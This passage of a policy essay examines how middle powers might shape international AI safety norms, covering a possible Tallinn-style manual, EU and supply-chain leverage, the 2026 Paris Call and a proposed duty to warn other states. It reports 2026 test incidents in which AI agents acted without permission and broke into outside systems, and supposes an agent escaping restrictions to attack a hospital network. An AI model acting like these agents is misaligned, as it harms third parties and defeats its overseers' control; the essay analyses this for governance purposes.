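| Who acts | Armed forces, intelligence agencies and criminals | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Pace of change | Techniques change quickly, but many rules depend on effects | Models change within months, and safety practices depend on what they can do |
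| Checking compliance | Operations are secret, but victims often notice the damage | Training and internal use are hidden, and a skipped test may have no victim |

The Tallinn experts had the UN Charter, the Geneva Conventions and decades of court rulings to work from. Even so, critics doubted that they only restated this law, and Tanodomdej warned that political activism could compromise scholars' role in identifying it. Most AI safety practices have no comparable body of law behind them. The practices of testing a model for dangerous abilities, protecting its weights from theft and stopping at a set level of risk come from company policies, voluntary codes and a few recent laws. A manual that presented them as existing international law would be wrong, and government lawyers would soon point this out.

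But norms can also spread without going through international law. In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, the international lawyer Thomas Burri traces how general ethical norms on AI directly influenced the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, while international law played only a marginal role. Experts on AI safety could try to influence legislation in the same way by writing a model text for legislators. Such a text would resemble the good practices in the Montreux Document more than the Tallinn Manual.

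The second difference is that Tallinn's main readers were government lawyers, who advise the people carrying out cyber operations. A frontier developer's lawyers work for a company, and international law places few duties on companies directly. According to NUS CIL, Simon Chesterman argued at the Singapore workshop that the actors who do most to shape AI tend to have the weakest reasons to welcome limits on it. A manual would therefore have to reach developers mainly through the governments that regulate them, above all in Washington and Beijing. The small number of frontier developers helps a little, because an expert group could invite all of them to one meeting. A company can also change its procedures without waiting for a parliament to ratify anything.

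The time it takes to write a manual is a more serious problem. The first Manual took about three years. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle keeps doubling every four to seven months, as the UN's scientific panel reported, that length will grow more than thirtyfold in three years. A rule about which tests to run would probably be out of date by the time it was published. Rules about harm should last longer. The "scale and effects" test for a use of force doesn't refer to any hacking technique, and governments still use it thirteen years later. An AI manual could likewise define duties by the results they require and leave test methods to an annex that a smaller group revises every few months.

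Verification was difficult for cyber operations too, which is one reason nobody can show that the Manual changed what powerful states do. It may be even harder for AI. If a developer skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, outsiders may never find out. But they can examine a model whose weights are public, and a system that breaks into someone's network usually leaves traces. Norms about harm to outsiders are therefore better candidates for a manual than norms about conduct inside a laboratory.

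### The law that already applies

Some international law covers harm from AI. The Partnership on AI's staff explain that states may not use AI agents to violate another state's sovereignty or to interfere coercively in its affairs. They add that states "arguably" have a duty of due diligence, meaning that a government must take reasonable care to stop activities on its territory from harming other countries. This duty could apply even when a private company's agent malfunctions. Coco and Dias (2023) devote a chapter, *‘Handle with Care’*, to due diligence in the use of AI technologies, but they wrote it in 2021, before the current generation of agents existed.

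*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that precaution is a general principle of international law and that the right to life therefore obliges states to regulate AI because it might threaten human existence. The second claim has some support in the courts. After methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993 and killed 39 people, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible because officials had known of the danger and failed to act. But inspectors had described that specific danger in a report, whereas experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Governments also disagree about whether precaution is binding law, and the Court has no authority over the United States or China.

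The law of state responsibility also has a gap. An AI agent's acts are not automatically attributed to the state where its developer is based, and states are usually responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. If an agent causes harm that even its developer didn't expect, the state could plausibly say that it had no reason to expect that harm either.

A Tallinn-style group could therefore write a fairly solid chapter on states' own use of AI, and a more contested one on what governments must do about private developers. It would find almost no law on how to train, test or release a model. The two chapters would still be useful, because a government that accepted a duty to prevent foreseeable harm would need a way to know what its companies were doing.

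### Leverage through EU law

A small state inside the EU can help write binding rules for a market of about 450 million people. Estonia has only about 0.3% of the EU's population and 7 of the 720 seats in the European Parliament, but each member state takes a turn chairing the Council, where governments negotiate laws. Slovenia, with about two million people, held the chair in November 2021 and added the first article on general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act. Slovenia helped bring the subject into the negotiations, but its article would have exempted most such systems, and the final law regulates them.

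It is unclear how far EU rules change what developers do elsewhere, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. The EU's data protection law spread because companies rebuilt their systems to comply and then had little reason to run a weaker version for other markets. Some argue that AI is different because a company can sell the same model everywhere and, at little cost, give only European customers the full documentation. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so a developer that signs the code may follow it worldwide.

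The second argument seems stronger for frontier models, since developers want to avoid training one twice. It is weaker when the safety measure is a filter or monitoring system that the developer can switch on for one region. A company can also delay a release in Europe, as several have done with AI products. LawAI's *Treaty-Following AI* raises the wider possibility that middle powers could set conditions for access to their markets. For most countries this would work only if they acted together, because few have a market that a large developer would mind losing.

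### Leverage through the supply chain

The Netherlands has a different source of power. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government can decide who buys them. It has never licensed one for export to China.

But the Dutch have used this power mainly to support American policy. The US government pressed for the ban on these machines and for the limits on older ones that the Netherlands announced in 2023. The machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government legal control over some exports. If the Dutch government tried to withhold machines from American chipmakers' suppliers until US developers accepted independent testing, it would be challenging an ally it depends on for defence. Any effect would also take years, because data centres already hold millions of advanced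 chips. The Dutch example shows that a small country can hold something the great powers need, but no country has yet traded access to such a thing for an AI safety commitment.

Other governments want strong positions in the supply chain too. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends specialising in one part of it as one of four ways for middle powers to gain more control over AI. Vietnam hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years, according to the Bennett School (2026). That share would bring jobs and some bargaining power, but buyers could find other suppliers, which they can't do with ASML. The United States is also organising these countries through Pax Silica, a supply-chain pact that it leads. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026)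 counts 24 signatories to the pact, which the EU joined in June. Members may find it harder to use their supply-chain positions against the United States.

### Brokers between rivals

Countries with less to withhold can try to make themselves useful to both the United States and China. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states" because they have technical skill and ties to both powers, though only Singapore is a small state.

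Tran argues that AI is opaque because even developers can't fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, and because companies and governments have reasons to keep their models secret. Neither great power can therefore be sure what the other's systems do or whether the other is keeping its promises. Regulators rely instead on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, which don't require them to understand the model. Tran compares this to medicines, which regulators approve after trials even when nobody knows exactly how they work. A trusted third country could run such checks and gain influence over the rules.

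The analogy leaves out the source of a medicines regulator's power, which is that companies can't sell a drug without submitting it to trials. Singapore could refuse to admit a model to its own market, but the developer would lose little. Singapore would also need access to the model, and the US government showed in September 2026 that it could interrupt even Britain's access. Both rivals would have to agree in advance to let a third country certify their systems, and there is no sign of this yet.

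Singapore has got further as a convener. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee of fourteen people, of whom five work at institutions in China, four in the United States and three in Singapore. The committee members agreed on research priorities, which is much easier than certifying a rival's model, but convening them gives Singapore contacts that a broker would need.

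Tran's strategies can also conflict with norm-building. One is to delay commitments and keep ties to both sides, and another is to align with each great power on selected subjects. Both may serve the country well, but a norm needs early supporters, and a state waiting to see which rules prevail is unlikely to be one.

### The case for middle-power coalitions, and against it

Supporters of coalitions accept that no middle power can match the United States or China alone. Brookings argues that middle powers can still keep some choice over their technology if they act together. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, wants them to build shared norms around new global threats, and quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, on forming a different coalition for each issue. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier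 cyber crises, in which countries did better by working together.

The policy researcher Anton Leicht thinks this approach overestimates what such countries can do about frontier AI. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his essays, Leicht argues that repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement have made the EU's AI Act falter, and that no international text can bind a US government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He also argues that technology rules used to spread abroad partly because few politicians noticed them, whereas politicians now notice AI rules. Leicht concludes that middle powers should concentrate on how people and companies use AI models. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* also recommends a focus on deployment, but for economic and military reasons, and treats safety as a means of making adoption possible.

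Schwab and colleagues tested this pessimism by examining the rules of twenty jurisdictions. They found more activity than a sceptic might expect, but most of it supports Leicht's description. Prohibitions dealt with how people use AI systems nearly four times as often as with what the systems can do. About four in five of the bodies responsible for the rules had mandates older than general-purpose AI. When governments looked at the models themselves, they mostly built capacity to observe them and placed few duties on developers.

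Schwab and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They think middle powers acting alone can't write treaties that restrain frontier developers, but can build the practical systems around them, such as those for reporting. They also argue that governments can fill many gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement. This seems right, but the study examined texts, not enforcement, so it can't show that any developer behaved differently. It is a stronger response to Leicht's claim that there is little to build on than to his claim that the great powers won't be moved.

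Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) holds that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. Britain has a strong testing institute and good contacts in Washington, but when the paper came out, Washington had just interrupted the institute's access to new American models. Because Britain can lose that access so easily, it has reason to be careful about leading a coalition that Washington dislikes. Chatham House has also observed that middle powers have become less willing to pursue strict rules because they worry about their access to frontier technology.

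The G20 may give Britain a better opening, because the United States and China both belong to it. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain should use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, and accepts that this would need both countries on board. Unlike a coalition of the willing, this plan would include the states that matter most, but either of them could block the result.

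### The Paris Call as a test

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron persuaded a small coalition of governments and companies to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the 2018 Paris Call on cybersecurity. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. A day later the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The totals differ because the Call remained open to new supporters.

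Four of the nine countries have fewer than 10 million people: Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone. The Call also cites the appeal for control of frontier AI that Finland and Norway had launched seven weeks earlier. Their appeal therefore reached the next negotiations, though France led those and many others were asking for the same things.

Some of the promises are quite specific:

- Developers will put in place ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
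- The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
- Governments will offer safe channels for whistleblowers.

Other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". The signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The first version, on the Canadian government's site, calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch government's version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list, but neither sets out a procedure for it.

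Who did not sign the Call matters more than its wording. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The nine governments that signed make up less than 5% of the UN's membership. The Call also sets no common limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth.

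The Paris Call is in one respect a step back from the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. Each company could choose its own levels, but the promise addressed the central problem. Fewer companies have joined the Paris Call, and they commit to less on this point.

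Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Call without needing the US government's permission, which shows that a coalition can get endorsements directly from some frontier developers while their government stays out. The Tallinn Manual had no comparable way to reach the people whose conduct it described. But the Call has not shown that these endorsements change anything. Outsiders can make an early check by seeing whether the repository exists and whether companies publish results in it that embarrass them.

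### Could the 2026 incidents play the part of the 2007 attacks?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the Institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. In some of the year's incidents, agents broke into outside organisations' systems. Harm from AI of all kinds was already rising. One public database listed 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, though such counts partly reflect how closely people are looking.

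A shock like this can make governments act. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, March 2026) argued that rivalry and commercial interests made global coordination close to impossible, and that governments and companies should prepare to use the opportunity a crisis might create. The Paris Call followed the July disclosures within four months and mentions "AI control incidents", so the disclosures probably had some influence. But they did not bring the United States or China into the agreement, which the crisis Chatham House had in mind was supposed to do.

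The 2007 attacks hit one country, which saw itself as the target, and people there blamed a hostile neighbour. Ordinary citizens could not reach their banks. By contrast, the AI incidents of 2026 mostly harmed scattered organisations, and the agents came from companies and testers who had not meant to attack anyone and who disclosed the incidents themselves. No government has had the same reason to make AI safety a national cause.

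The incidents could also make governments less willing to cooperate. If a model can break into foreign networks, intelligence agencies may want it for themselves, and a government may prefer to keep its failures secret.

Estonia's experience suggests that preparation matters as much as the shock. It had proposed its cyber centre three years before the attacks, so it had a plan to offer when other governments became interested. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 shows this even better. The Soviet Union did not acknowledge the accident publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation two days later. By September governments had adopted a treaty requiring members to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. They could move so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on such notice in 1985. A group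 that wants to use the next AI incident to establish a norm should have a draft ready before it happens.

### A worked example: warning other countries

Such a draft could begin with one norm: if a state learns that an AI system on its territory has caused or is about to cause serious harm in another country, it should promptly warn that country's government.

Suppose a company in country A trains an agent and runs it in a data centre in country B. The agent escapes its restrictions and breaks into a hospital network in country C. The hospital takes this for an ordinary intrusion, and C's government suspects its rival, country D. A warning from A or B could help the hospital recover and prevent a dangerous mistake. Each should warn C if it knows what happened, since either might assume that the other already had.

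A duty to warn of known, serious danger has more law behind it than most AI safety practices. After mines in Albanian waters killed 44 sailors on two British warships in 1946, the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and had a duty to warn approaching ships. In 2001 the International Law Commission drafted articles on preventing cross-border harm, which tell a state to notify others of an emergency without delay. But the articles cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, and governments have not turned them into a treaty. Some governments also doubt that due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish one. A careful manual would therefore describe the duty to warn as well-supported law, record the doubts about applying it to software, and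 present any deadline in hours as a proposal.

The drafting group should include international lawyers, people who handle cyber incidents, engineers who can tell an AI agent's actions from a human hacker's, and staff from several AI developers. It should have American and Chinese members from the start, since the first Tallinn group's narrow membership damaged its authority. The CCDCOE has the experience but is affiliated with NATO, so a partnership might work better. Estonia already accepts a duty to stop harmful operations from its territory, Singapore can bring in Chinese experts, and Switzerland could present a draft at its summit in June 2027. Since 2024 UN members have also had a directory of government contacts for cyber incidents, which could be used to send the warnings.

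**Critical states.** The United States and China come first because most frontier developers are based there. Their presidents agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents, so the two countries have already accepted a version of the idea between themselves. Countries that host large data centres also matter, including Ireland and Singapore, which each have fewer than 10 million people. Host countries could start following the norm on their own before asking others to do the same.

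One likely objection is that governments may not know about an incident in time. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and an agent that escapes control may not count as one unless someone dies or is injured. A comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues found that neither Californian nor EU rules require developers to report near misses, or count related incidents together when each is too small to report alone. A norm between governments would therefore need companies to report faster, perhaps within a day, but only what they knew by then.

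Intelligence agencies will object that a warning could reveal their operations. The nuclear treaty dealt with a similar problem by making it voluntary to report weapons accidents. An exemption for deliberate state operations would make the AI norm easier to accept, but a government could then hide an accident by calling it an operation.

Companies will worry that giving a warning exposes them to lawsuits, and governments will worry about blame. The text could state that a warning is not an admission of fault, as accident reports often do, but that would not remove every penalty. When South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. Supporters of an AI norm would have to promise help and restraint in return for early warnings, or governments will learn to delay them.

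Open-weight models are the hardest case. Once anyone can download a model, the developer and its government may not know who is running it. The norm would then apply to the country where the servers are only if officials there found out, and often no one would give any warning.

**What would count as uptake.** Each level needs its own evidence, and it is better to choose it before the campaign begins.

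| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Discussed | Legal advisers from the United States, China and the main data-centre countries comment on a draft |
| Used in negotiations | Delegations propose its wording at the UN or the Geneva summit |
| Endorsed by states | Washington or Beijing accepts it in a text open to other countries |
| Written into official rules | A law makes developers report harm abroad quickly and tells an agency to pass the report on |
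| Followed | A government warns a country that is not its ally about an incident that would otherwise have stayed secret |

The last test is demanding, and some warnings would remain confidential. But unlike breaches of most laboratory practices, a failure to warn may come to light later, when the victim traces the harm and asks when the other government knew. If investigators found that it had known for weeks and said nothing, other countries could publicly call this a breach. If the government replied that it had no duty to warn, the norm would have failed to take hold there, but if it claimed that it had not known, or had tried to warn, it would be accepting that the duty existed.
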